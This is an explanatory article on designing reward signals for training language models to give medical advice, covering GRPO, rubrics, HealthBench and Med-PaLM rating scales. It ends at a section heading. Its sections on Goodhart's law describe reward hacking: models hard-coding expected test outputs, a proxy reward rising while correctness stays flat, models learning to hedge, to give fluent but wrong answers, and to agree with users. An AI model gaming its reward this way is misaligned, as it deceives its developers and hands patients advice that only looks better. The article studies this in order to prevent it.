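# Specifying rewards for medical advice from language models

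## What a reward is and why medical answers resist one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving each thing it does a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the program so that high scores become more frequent. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to write fluently from a vast body of text. When the task is arithmetic or code, a computer can check the answer and compute the reward. No existing program checks medical advice in the same way, so anyone training a model to give it must first decide what to base the reward on.

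That decision affects many people. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a product announcement from July, reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave 230 million, but Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* dates that figure to January, so the growth probably took about half a year. These are OpenAI's own counts. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides independent data from a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten.

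### How a score changes a model

The model in training goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a rule for producing answers. It picks its words partly by chance, so the same question put to it several times draws several different answers. Training exploits that spread. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a procedure that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, the model writes a group of answers to one question and each answer gets a reward. The training program then works out how far each reward lies from the group's average:

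advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. To prevent sudden large changes in the model, the program limits the effect of any one update and applies a penalty for drifting far from an earlier version of the model.

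Suppose four answers earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Dividing each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 give exactly the same advantages. A small difference between scores can therefore push the model as hard as a large one, which does no harm when the scores are exact but considerable harm when the difference is only noise in the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a variant that leaves out the division for a related reason. The advantages also depend only on how the answers compare with one another, so if all four are dangerous, the one with the best score still becomes more likely.

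The method works very well on problems with known answers. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked solutions. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer and the layout were correct. During training, its average score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

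### Where the number can come from

R1-Zero learned from a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known correct one. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final result in a fixed place, such as a box, where the program could find it. For programming tasks, the program checked whether the code passed a set of tests.

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever and won't settle. Do we need to go to the hospital?" The answer has no boxed result to check. The older way round this is a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate an answer. Usually a person reads two answers and picks the better one, but a machine can also make the comparison. For questions outside mathematics and code, *DeepSeek-R1* used another language model to compare each pair of answers four times, in shuffled order, and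 kept the 66,000 pairs on which that model showed a clear preference. The reward model trained on those pairs could then score any new answer at once, though its predictions are least reliable for answers unlike any in the pairs.

A rubric is a checklist for judging answers to one question, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. A grader, usually another language model, marks which criteria the answer meets. Lambert describes rubrics as an attempt to get something close to a verifiable reward where no answer key exists, since "does the reply ask the baby's age?" is much easier to answer than "is this good advice?"

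A rule must then combine the separate verdicts into one score, a step called aggregation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the rule used by HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including penalties, and divides by the total of the positive points. An invented rubric for the parent's message might give 5 points for asking the baby's age, 3 for listing the signs that call for urgent care and 2 for plain language, and subtract 4 for naming a dose of medicine without knowing the baby's weight. A reply that asks the age, lists the signs and names a dose without knowing the weight, in heavy jargon, scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 0.4. A plainly worded reply that lists the signs but doesn't ask the age or mention medicine scores 0.5. Whoever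 chose the points has made a clinical judgment, perhaps without noticing, that the second reply is better.

### When the score and the quality come apart

A score from a reward model or a rubric is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual formal account, which has a true objective that nobody can observe directly and a proxy built from human labels, machine labels or programmatic checks. The proxy is faulty whenever it ranks two answers in a different order from the true objective. Small faults may matter little when a developer is only measuring a finished model, but they matter more in training, which searches for high scores and will find answers that the proxy scores too highly.

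In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) collects well-known cases, including a program in a racing game that spun in circles to gather points and never finished the race. Language models have also written code that hard-codes the tests' expected outputs instead of solving the general problem. The second case shows that verifiable rewards can be hacked too, because a program can carry out its check correctly and still be checking the wrong thing.

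Economists recognised this pattern before computer scientists did. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, originally concerned statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. Lambert gives the familiar later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He also distinguishes the problem from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward may still score well on new questions when judged by the proxy. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the score measures the wrong thing.

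An experiment on legal reasoning shows how far a proxy reward can diverge from the true one. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on a proxy that favoured certain surface features of its answers, and also tracked a true reward for correctness. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, so anyone watching only the proxy would have thought the model was improving greatly. The strictest definition of reward hacking in the literature requires the true reward to fall, so this case does not qualify. That distinction would matter little to a patient, whose advice would look steadily better without becoming more correct.

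*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites two pieces of theoretical work that bear directly on medicine. Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four variants. In the mildest, choosing the top scorer also selects for whatever error raised its score. In the adversarial variant, the optimiser seeks out the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure. Wang and Huang proved that an agent which optimises a score with finitely many dimensions must neglect the dimensions that the score leaves out. This applies to every rubric, because every rubric is finite. If the one for the fever message has no criterion about the family's distance from a hospital, training gives the model no reason to consider that distance and encourages it to write about things that earn points instead.

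DeepSeek's engineers did not use learned reward models for mathematics or code, because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs. They had no alternative for general questions, the category that medical advice falls into, so they limited how long training relied on them. In the last training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, only the final 400 of 1,700 steps used rewards based on preferences.

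### Three obstacles in one message

Competent physicians will disagree about what to tell the parent. One would send the family in at once, another would have them watch the baby overnight and call a nurse if certain signs appear, and a third would refuse to advise before hearing more. All three responses may be defensible. One of the main disagreements among proposals for a medical reward is over how often physicians split in this way and whether the splits carry information.

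Averaging physicians' scores does not solve the problem. Suppose one physician gives "go now" a score of 1.0 and "watch overnight" 0.2, while a colleague gives the reverse. Both give 0.7 to a reply that fever has many causes and the parent might consider speaking to a professional. The two firm answers each average 0.6 and the vague one averages 0.7, so GRPO makes the vague one more likely, although it was neither physician's first choice. Lambert lists this kind of hedging among the common signs that a chatbot has been trained too much on a proxy.

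The second obstacle is that the message leaves out most of the facts that determine the right answer. A fever means something different in a newborn than in a sturdy toddler, and a history of serious illness also changes what it means. The right advice also depends on where the family lives. IBTimes UK's *Dr. ChatGPT?* gives OpenAI's definition of a "hospital desert" as a place more than 30 minutes' drive from a general or children's hospital. People in such places in the United States send ChatGPT about 580,000 health messages a week, according to The Independent's *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*. "Come back if she gets worse" is reasonable advice for a family ten minutes from an emergency department but may be poor advice for one two hours away. The two families may well have typed the same message, in which case no single score for that reply can be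 right for both.

A good reward would probably favour replies that ask for missing facts. But a reply that only asks questions delays help for someone who needs it now, and the person may not know which facts matter. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a 2026 NPR report, has an example from Andrew Bean of Oxford University, whose team gave volunteers medical scenarios and had them consult chatbots. Two volunteers described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote of the worst headache of their life, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and rest at home. The aspirin reply might look unremarkable if scored only against the volunteer's message, because the model never received the facts that made it wrong. Across the study, 43% of participants made the right decision about what to do next,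 though OpenAI objects that the researchers tested an older version of ChatGPT.

After the conversation ends, the company that trained the model almost never learns whether the baby recovered. Even good news would be hard to interpret, since most people with a minor illness get better whatever anyone tells them. A chess program gets a result at the end of every game, but a medical chatbot doesn't, and the signals that do come back measure something other than the patient's outcome. Users ask the chatbot to generate its answer again, close the tab or write an angry message, all of which Lambert discusses as possible feedback for training. They also say whether they were satisfied. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful.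 In the Rutgers data, health's share of ChatGPT conversations peaks close to five in the morning. A parent who is told "it's probably nothing" at that hour may well find the answer helpful, whether or not it is correct.

Companies can monitor the text of a model's answers. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That is a real improvement, but an answer with no factual errors can still send home a family that needed care. Medical records would be better evidence of what happened after the advice, and since July users in the United States have been able to connect theirs to ChatGPT. OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on those records or on conversations that draw on them. This protects patients, but it also rules out one of the few ways to base a reward on outcomes.

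Researchers have put forward six main answers to the question of what the score should rest on:

- Ratings of whole answers: physicians and lay readers judge each reply on several scales, such as accuracy and possible harm, and the reward follows their verdict.
- Physician-written checklists: doctors draw up a rubric for each case, and a grader awards the points.
- Confirmed diagnoses: the model earns its reward by naming the disease that tissue, laboratory results or the course of the illness later established.
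- Clinical guidelines: the score measures how well the advice agrees with the published recommendations of a professional or public body.
- Harm-weighted errors: each mistake costs as much as the damage it could do, so that a missed emergency weighs more than a needless trip to hospital.
- Patient outcomes: the reward depends on what happens to the people who receive the advice.

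## Rating whole answers on several scales, as Med-PaLM did

The first proposal is to have people read each whole answer and rate it on several scales, because an answer can be good in some respects and bad in others. It can be accurate but so long that a tired parent misses the sentence that matters, or kind and clear but wrong. A trained reader can weigh all this, even in an answer that nobody foresaw. For example, a reply about the feverish baby might include advice to use a proper thermometer because forehead strips give unreliable readings. The author of a checklist might never have thought of that, but a paediatrician would see its value and give it credit on a broad scale such as completeness.

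The main attraction of such broad scales is that a physician judging "possible harm" can count a danger that no one listed beforehand, although Wang and Huang's proof that an agent neglects whatever a finite score leaves out also covers rating scales. The scales also stay the same for every question, whereas HealthBench needs a new checklist for each conversation.

### The Med-PaLM scales

The best-known scales come from Google's work on Med-PaLM, a version of its PaLM language model adapted to medicine. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, held interviews and focus groups with clinicians in Britain, the United States and India to find out what an answer should be judged on. Three clinicians then rated trial answers, and the researchers revised the wording and instructions until the ratings converged. Clinicians judged each answer on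 these points:

- Scientific consensus: whether the answer agrees with it or opposes it, or whether no consensus exists.
- Harm: how severe the harm could be if someone acted on the answer, and how likely.
- Comprehension, retrieval and reasoning: whether the answer shows correct reading of the question, recall of medical knowledge and reasoning, and, as separate questions, whether it shows incorrect ones.
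- Content: whether it leaves out something it should include, or includes something it shouldn't.
- Bias: whether any of it would be inaccurate or inapplicable for a particular group of patients.

People without medical training answered two further questions: does the answer address what the person wanted to know, and is it helpful?

The test used 140 questions that the public asks, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" One set of answers came from clinicians, one from Med-PaLM, and one from Flan-PaLM, the general-purpose model from which the team had built Med-PaLM. One of nine other clinicians rated each answer without knowing its source. One of five lay raters, all in India, also rated each answer.

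| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| show correct recall of knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| contain biased information | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
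| address the question (lay raters) | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| are helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM almost matched the clinicians on consensus and harm, but its answers contained inappropriate or incorrect material about 13 times as often as theirs. It did slightly worse on this scale than the model it came from, though it left out far less. The researchers suggest that Med-PaLM had learned to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes. This trade-off is the study's best evidence for rating each scale separately, because a single overall mark would probably have hidden it when nearly everything else improved.

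Raters scored the models' answers after training, and these ratings were not used as a reward. Med-PaLM learned by imitating 65 example answers that clinicians had written and approved, and its successor, Med-PaLM 2, also learned from examples. So neither study shows what happens when a model is trained to score well on these scales.

### Comparing answers in pairs

By the time of Med-PaLM 2, good answers were hard to tell apart on these scales. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated answers to the same 140 questions one at a time and found no clear difference between the model's answers and those of other physicians. The 2023 preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, reports that 91.7% of the model's answers agreed with consensus, compared with 92.1%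 of the physicians'.

The team then showed raters answers from Med-PaLM 2 and a physician side by side for 1,066 questions and asked which was better on each of nine axes. A comparison can show which answer is better even when both would earn the top mark on a scale. For agreement with medical consensus, raters preferred Med-PaLM 2 in 72.9% of cases and the physician in 11.8%, and called the rest ties. They favored Med-PaLM 2 on every axis except inaccurate or irrelevant material, where they found more in its answers in 26.6% of cases and more in the physicians' answers in 14.1%.

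Singhal and colleagues accept that length may have helped Med-PaLM 2's results. Its median answer to the smaller set of questions was 794 characters long, compared with 337.5 for the physicians. They add that a longer answer isn't always better, because when the right advice depends on a patient's history, asking about that history may be more helpful than listing every possible cause.

The models also differed on harder questions. The researchers wrote 240 adversarial questions, designed to draw out harmful or biased answers, on subjects such as suicide, drug use and access to care. These later became part of the EquityMedQA collection. Raters judged 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to have a low likelihood of harm, against 79.4% of Med-PaLM's. They judged that only 76.9% of Med-PaLM 2's answers agreed with consensus, well below its figure on ordinary questions.

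The results also depended on who did the rating. A pilot used 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford. Specialist raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, while generalist raters liked the two about equally. Both groups preferred a specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. As models improve, fewer people will probably be able to grade their answers reliably.

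Both Med-PaLM studies rated single replies, so neither could give a model proper credit for asking a useful question and then using the answer. Google's AMIE conducts whole consultations, so it needed scales that covered this skill. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes how AMIE's developers adapted them from a patient questionnaire of Britain's General Medical Council, a clinical skills examination called PACES and a review of good practice in communication. The Royal College of Physicians uses PACES to examine how well doctors take a history, as *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) explains, so these scales had a longer record than Med-PaLM's, which its creators never formally validated. In the 2024 study, specialists rated AMIE significantly better than primary care physicians on 28 of 32 axes, and actors playing patients did so on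 24 of 26.

Later studies extended the method. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), ten specialists rated care over three successive visits. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) used the PACES scales in a working primary care clinic. Evaluators judged, among other things, how fully AMIE elicited a patient's medication history and concerns.

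### From several scales to one reward

Training requires a single number for each of a great many answers. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each training step. If three physicians each rated every answer on Med-PaLM's 12 clinical axes, they would have to make 18,432 judgments per step. In practice, people would rate a sample and reward models would score the rest, usually with one model or one output for each axis.

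The raters can supply marks or comparisons. With marks, a reward model learns to predict the number a rater would give. With comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score r and ties the scores to the raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If two answers have equal scores, raters would be equally likely to choose either one. If A's score is 1 higher, they would choose A about 73% of the time.

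The developer then combines the axes, most simply as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … 

When axes are weighted equally, those with more widely spread scores count for more. The Med-PaLM 2 comparisons illustrate this roughly. Excluding ties, raters were about ten times as likely to say that the physician's answer omitted more as to say that the model's did, which gives the model a lead of 2.3. On inaccurate or irrelevant content, physicians led by only 0.6. Adding the two scores with equal weights would therefore make completeness count for more than three times as much as accuracy and relevance. A developer can correct this by putting the axes on a common scale first, but must still choose the weights.

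This example shows how much the choice can matter. Reply A to the parent of the feverish baby is warm and thorough, but it advises waiting until morning without asking the baby's age. Reply B curtly asks the age, lists the danger signs and says when to go to the hospital immediately. The scores are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from harm | 0.5 | 0.9 |
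| Completeness | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Helpfulness to a lay reader | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reward with equal weights | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Reward with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

A wins when the three axes have equal weight. If the other two axes share the remaining weight equally, B wins once harm's weight passes 3/7, or about 0.43. The change is abrupt under GRPO, because a group of just these two replies gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, however narrow the gap. With the same ratings, training pushes the model fully towards A at a harm weight of 0.42 and equally hard towards B at 0.44.

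*ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model on simulated consultations, uses a reward of this kind. It has 26 scales in six weighted groups, each marked from 1 to 5 and converted to a number between 0 and 1. Diagnostic accuracy, a single scale, carries 2/9 of the clinical score, while four scales for taking the patient's history share 1/9. If those four count equally, an extra mark for accuracy adds eight times as much to the score as an extra mark on any one of them. The reward also subtracts penalties, including some for safety failures. A separate call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, rather than a human rater, produces the mark on each scale.

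A weighted sum lets a high score on one scale offset a low score on another, which is how reply A could win. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), the model receives a weighted total of eight scores after each turn of a consultation, covering qualities such as reasoning, accuracy and completeness, but only if the turn contains no violation. If advising a wait until morning without knowing the baby's age counted as a violation, reply A would lose under any weights. This rule moves the hard judgment from choosing the weights to defining a violation, and a physician may find that definition easier to inspect.

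No fixed set of weights is likely to suit every conversation. Completeness matters more in an explanation of a new diagnosis than in a message to someone with crushing chest pain. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) argues that medical priorities vary and that regions and hospital departments have their own standards. Its method links the dimensions of quality to the clinical scenario and replaces the single aggregated score with a reward that keeps the dimensions distinct.

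Someone must also choose the axes. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models and automated judges on questions with medical images, uses accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. It includes creativity but has no separate axis for harm. A reward built on these six axes would train a rather different adviser from one built on Med-PaLM's twelve.

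### Thin ratings and general impressions

In the first Med-PaLM study, one clinician rated each answer. This is acceptable for comparing models, because individual raters' errors partly cancel out over 140 questions. Even so, the gap of 0.3 percentage points between Med-PaLM and the clinicians on agreement with scientific consensus amounts to less than one answer. But training depends on the ratings of individual answers, and one severe or distracted rater can cause two answers to be ranked in the wrong order.

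The Med-PaLM 2 team used three raters per answer on the 140 questions and reported very good agreement, with a kappa above 0.8 on 10 of the 12 axes. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers chose Randolph's version of kappa because raters rarely found some faults. It sets chance agreement at 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. But most of these answers were good. Two raters who each approved 95% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree 90.5% of the time and reach a kappa of 0.81. A high kappa here therefore does not show that physicians would pick out the same bad answers, which matters most for a reward.

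A reward model learns from thousands of marks, so random errors, such as those caused by carelessness, tend to cancel out. But it also learns any biases that most raters share, such as a liking for long answers.

Noise in the ratings is more harmful when scores are close together. *PulseMind* (2026) reports that the models it compared all received high average ratings, between 4.01 and 4.35. With scores this close, GRPO can turn a rater's arbitrary preference into a strong training signal. *PulseMind* therefore bases the reward on comparisons between each new answer and those of five other models, rather than on absolute scores.

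Halo effects are harder to remove. A reader who likes an answer overall may score it higher on every scale. If that overall impression determined every score, twelve axes would carry no more information than one, and the weights would not matter. AMIE's lead on 28 of 32 axes could mean that it was better in nearly every respect, or that specialists liked its consultations overall and scored them higher on most axes as a result.

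An experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) suggests that knowing an answer's source can shift its ratings on several scales at once. Physicians rated answers by doctors and by an AI model for accuracy, strength and completeness. Among six physicians who did not know the source, the ratings did not differ significantly on any scale. Three others, who did know, rated the AI's answers significantly lower on all three. The groups were small and contained different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hiding the source, as the Med-PaLM and AMIE studies did, removes the effect of the label, but raters still see an answer's length and tone.

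Raters do distinguish between some qualities, though. The physicians who preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight axes still rated it lower on the ninth. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient actors gave AMIE and primary care physicians almost the same scores for politeness, 0.89 and 0.88, and identical scores for listening. For assessing the patient's condition, they gave AMIE 0.91 and the physicians 0.81. A pure halo effect, in which one overall impression determines every score, would not produce that pattern. Most likely, the axes overlap heavily but not completely, so the number of scales overstates how much information goes into a reward.

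### Lay readers and fluent mistakes

Lay raters cost less than physicians, and they are the people who have to understand the advice. They can also find a wrong answer convincing. Shekar and colleagues tested this in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025). They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health forum, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

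Members of the public then rated a selection without knowing where the answers came from.

| Lay ratings | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Tendency to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

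The inaccurate answers did about as well as the doctors' answers, with no significant differences between the two. The three kinds of answer had similar word counts, so length was not the reason. But readers found the AI's text easier to understand, even when it was inaccurate.

There are fair reasons not to read too much into this. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors on such a forum usually answer as volunteers and may not have given their best work. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients. Physicians who did not know the source also saw no significant difference between the AI's answers and the doctors', so a lay reader who preferred the AI wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

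For a reward, the comparison between the two AI columns matters more, because training chooses among a model's own answers. On average, lay readers trusted the accurate answers more, but by only 0.2 points on a scale where individual ratings varied by about a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one lay rating of each answer would put an accurate answer above an inaccurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More raters would reduce the random error, but they would not correct the cases where an inaccurate answer reads so well that most people trust it. The model would learn to produce those answers, much as rewarding approval can teach a model to agree with its user.

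Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, so lay raters see fewer wrong answers, but this doesn't help them recognise the ones they do see. A more persuasive defence is to divide the work, as the Med-PaLM researchers did by asking lay raters only about relevance and helpfulness and leaving accuracy and harm to clinicians. Even so, lay raters can give a fluent but wrong answer a high mark for helpfulness, and a weighted sum would add that mark to the reward. A developer could avoid this by counting lay marks only for answers that pass the clinicians' scales for accuracy and harm. Reply A would then get no credit for its warmth unless it asked the baby's age.

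## Scoring answers against checklists that physicians write for each case

For each case, a physician writes one checklist of what a good answer should contain and what it must avoid. A grader then uses the checklist to score the model's answers, so scoring more answers takes no more of the physician's time. If physicians rated whole answers instead, they would have to read every new one.

A checklist also lets other people dispute the physician's judgement. If a reply fails the criterion "tells the parent to take a baby under three months to hospital", anyone can see what was missing, which they couldn't tell from a score of 3 out of 5 for completeness. A second paediatrician can also object to the criterion before training begins. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case, has the grader give a short reason with every verdict, so a reader can trace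 a low score to particular items.

Checklists also suit cases with more than one good answer. *MedRealMM* (2026) draws on real online consultations in China, where several replies may be equally appropriate. It uses the original doctor's reply only to draft the criteria, and any reply that meets them scores well. Checklists have a further advantage in GRPO training: every answer in a group is scored against the same criteria, so none gets a lower score because it went to a stricter rater.

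### HealthBench

OpenAI released the best-known collection of such checklists, HealthBench, in May 2025. OpenAI generated some of its 5,000 conversations by machine, collected others from people trying to make models fail, and then selected for difficulty. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries took part, and the checklists contain 48,562 criteria, or just under ten per conversation. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the model being tested writes one reply to the user's last message. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then grades that reply against the criteria.

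The conversations fall into seven themes. The counts come from *HealthBench*, the guide to a version of the test in Inspect Evals, a collection backed by the British government.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | fits the advice to local resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | copes with ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence |
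| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | suits the reader, lay or professional |
| Context seeking | 594 | notices missing facts and asks for them |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | recognises an emergency and sends the person to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | handles clinical notes and records accurately |
| Response depth | 360 | gives as much detail as the task needs |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). Unlike the Med-PaLM scales, these axes do not include one for harm. A dangerous omission and a trivial one both count as incompleteness and differ only in the points assigned to them.

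HealthBench scores a reply by dividing the points it earns, minus any penalties, by the total positive points available. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. An invented rubric for this question might have these five criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk | +8 | met | not met |
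| Suggests paracetamol | +5 | met | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | not met | met |
| Asks about numbness or trouble passing urine | +3 | not met | met |
| Says a few days of ibuprofen are safe | −9 | not met | met |

The positive points total 20. The short reply scores (8 + 5) / 20, or 0.65. The long reply meets more criteria but scores (5 + 4 + 3 − 9) / 20, or 0.15. A reply containing only the false reassurance would score −0.45. HealthBench allows negative scores for single replies and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1.

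Dividing by the positive total lets OpenAI average scores across conversations with long and short rubrics. The division makes no difference in GRPO, because all the answers in a group share the same divisor, which cancels out when the advantage is calculated. A criterion affects training only if the answers in a group differ on it. If every answer warns against ibuprofen, the 8 points for the warning raise all the scores equally and the model learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing from the criterion if no answer gives the warning, however many points the physician assigned to it.

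Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 recur across cases. These describe important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, and OpenAI gathered the 3,671 conversations where they apply into a separate test, HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports scores between 95 and 96 out of 100 on this test for all five recent models. Training a leading model on these criteria would therefore now improve it little, although the remaining failures could still be serious.

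### What the scores measure

At launch, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 on the full test and its older GPT-4o scored 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians scored 0.13 when they wrote replies without AI and 0.48 when they could start from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models. Those models' answers alone scored 0.49.

These figures don't show that o3 was more than four times as good at medicine as a doctor. OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. Completeness also makes up the largest share of the criteria, so a busy clinician's three-sentence reply will miss many points even if it gives the most important advice.

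Length also affects comparisons between models. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now lowers the scores of answers longer than 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones. On HealthBench, the score changes by 2.99 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters above or below that length. Before adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760, so the adjustment puts Astra ahead, with 58.3 to GPT-5.5's 56.5.

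The rate is only 0.20 points on HealthBench Consensus. Presumably extra text does little to help a model show the few behaviours that physicians agree are essential, and adds points mostly on the many case-specific items.

OpenAI believes the best models are close to HealthBench's noise ceiling, the level above which differences in score mostly reflect errors in the test. Some of these errors probably come from physicians disagreeing over the criteria. OpenAI recommends a newer test for measuring further progress.

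### HealthBench Professional

That test, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026 and covers clinicians' questions to chatbots in three areas: consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reviews the work of Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues at OpenAI and describes how 190 physicians narrowed 15,079 candidate conversations to 525 tasks. For each task, one physician held the conversation, wrote the rubric and rated the model's answer. Other physicians then checked the case and its criteria and resolved any ambiguities. Each criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points.

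About a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to make a model fail, and OpenAI included difficult cases at about 3.5 times their natural frequency. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are bad. The length adjustment here is 1.47 points per 500 characters. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowers its raw score by 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

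For comparison, OpenAI had physicians in the relevant specialty write answers with unlimited time and web access but no AI. The April scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The September scores come from the system card and OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | September 2026 |
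| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | April 2026 |

OpenAI built the test, supplied the grader and makes the product that led at launch, but there are reasons not to dismiss the results. OpenAI published the tasks, so its rivals can run them. It chose the difficult tasks based on how poorly its own models did on them, which should lower those models' scores. OpenAI also found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

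The comparison with physicians is harder to interpret. ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored them 64.1 to 32.1 on writing and documentation, but only 51.0 to 42.7 on consultations. On consultations it did no better than GPT-5.4, its underlying model, so its advantage over that model came largely from writing and documentation. On difficult cases drawn from ordinary use rather than from deliberate attempts to make the model fail, its score and the physicians' did not differ significantly.

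### Turning a checklist into a reward

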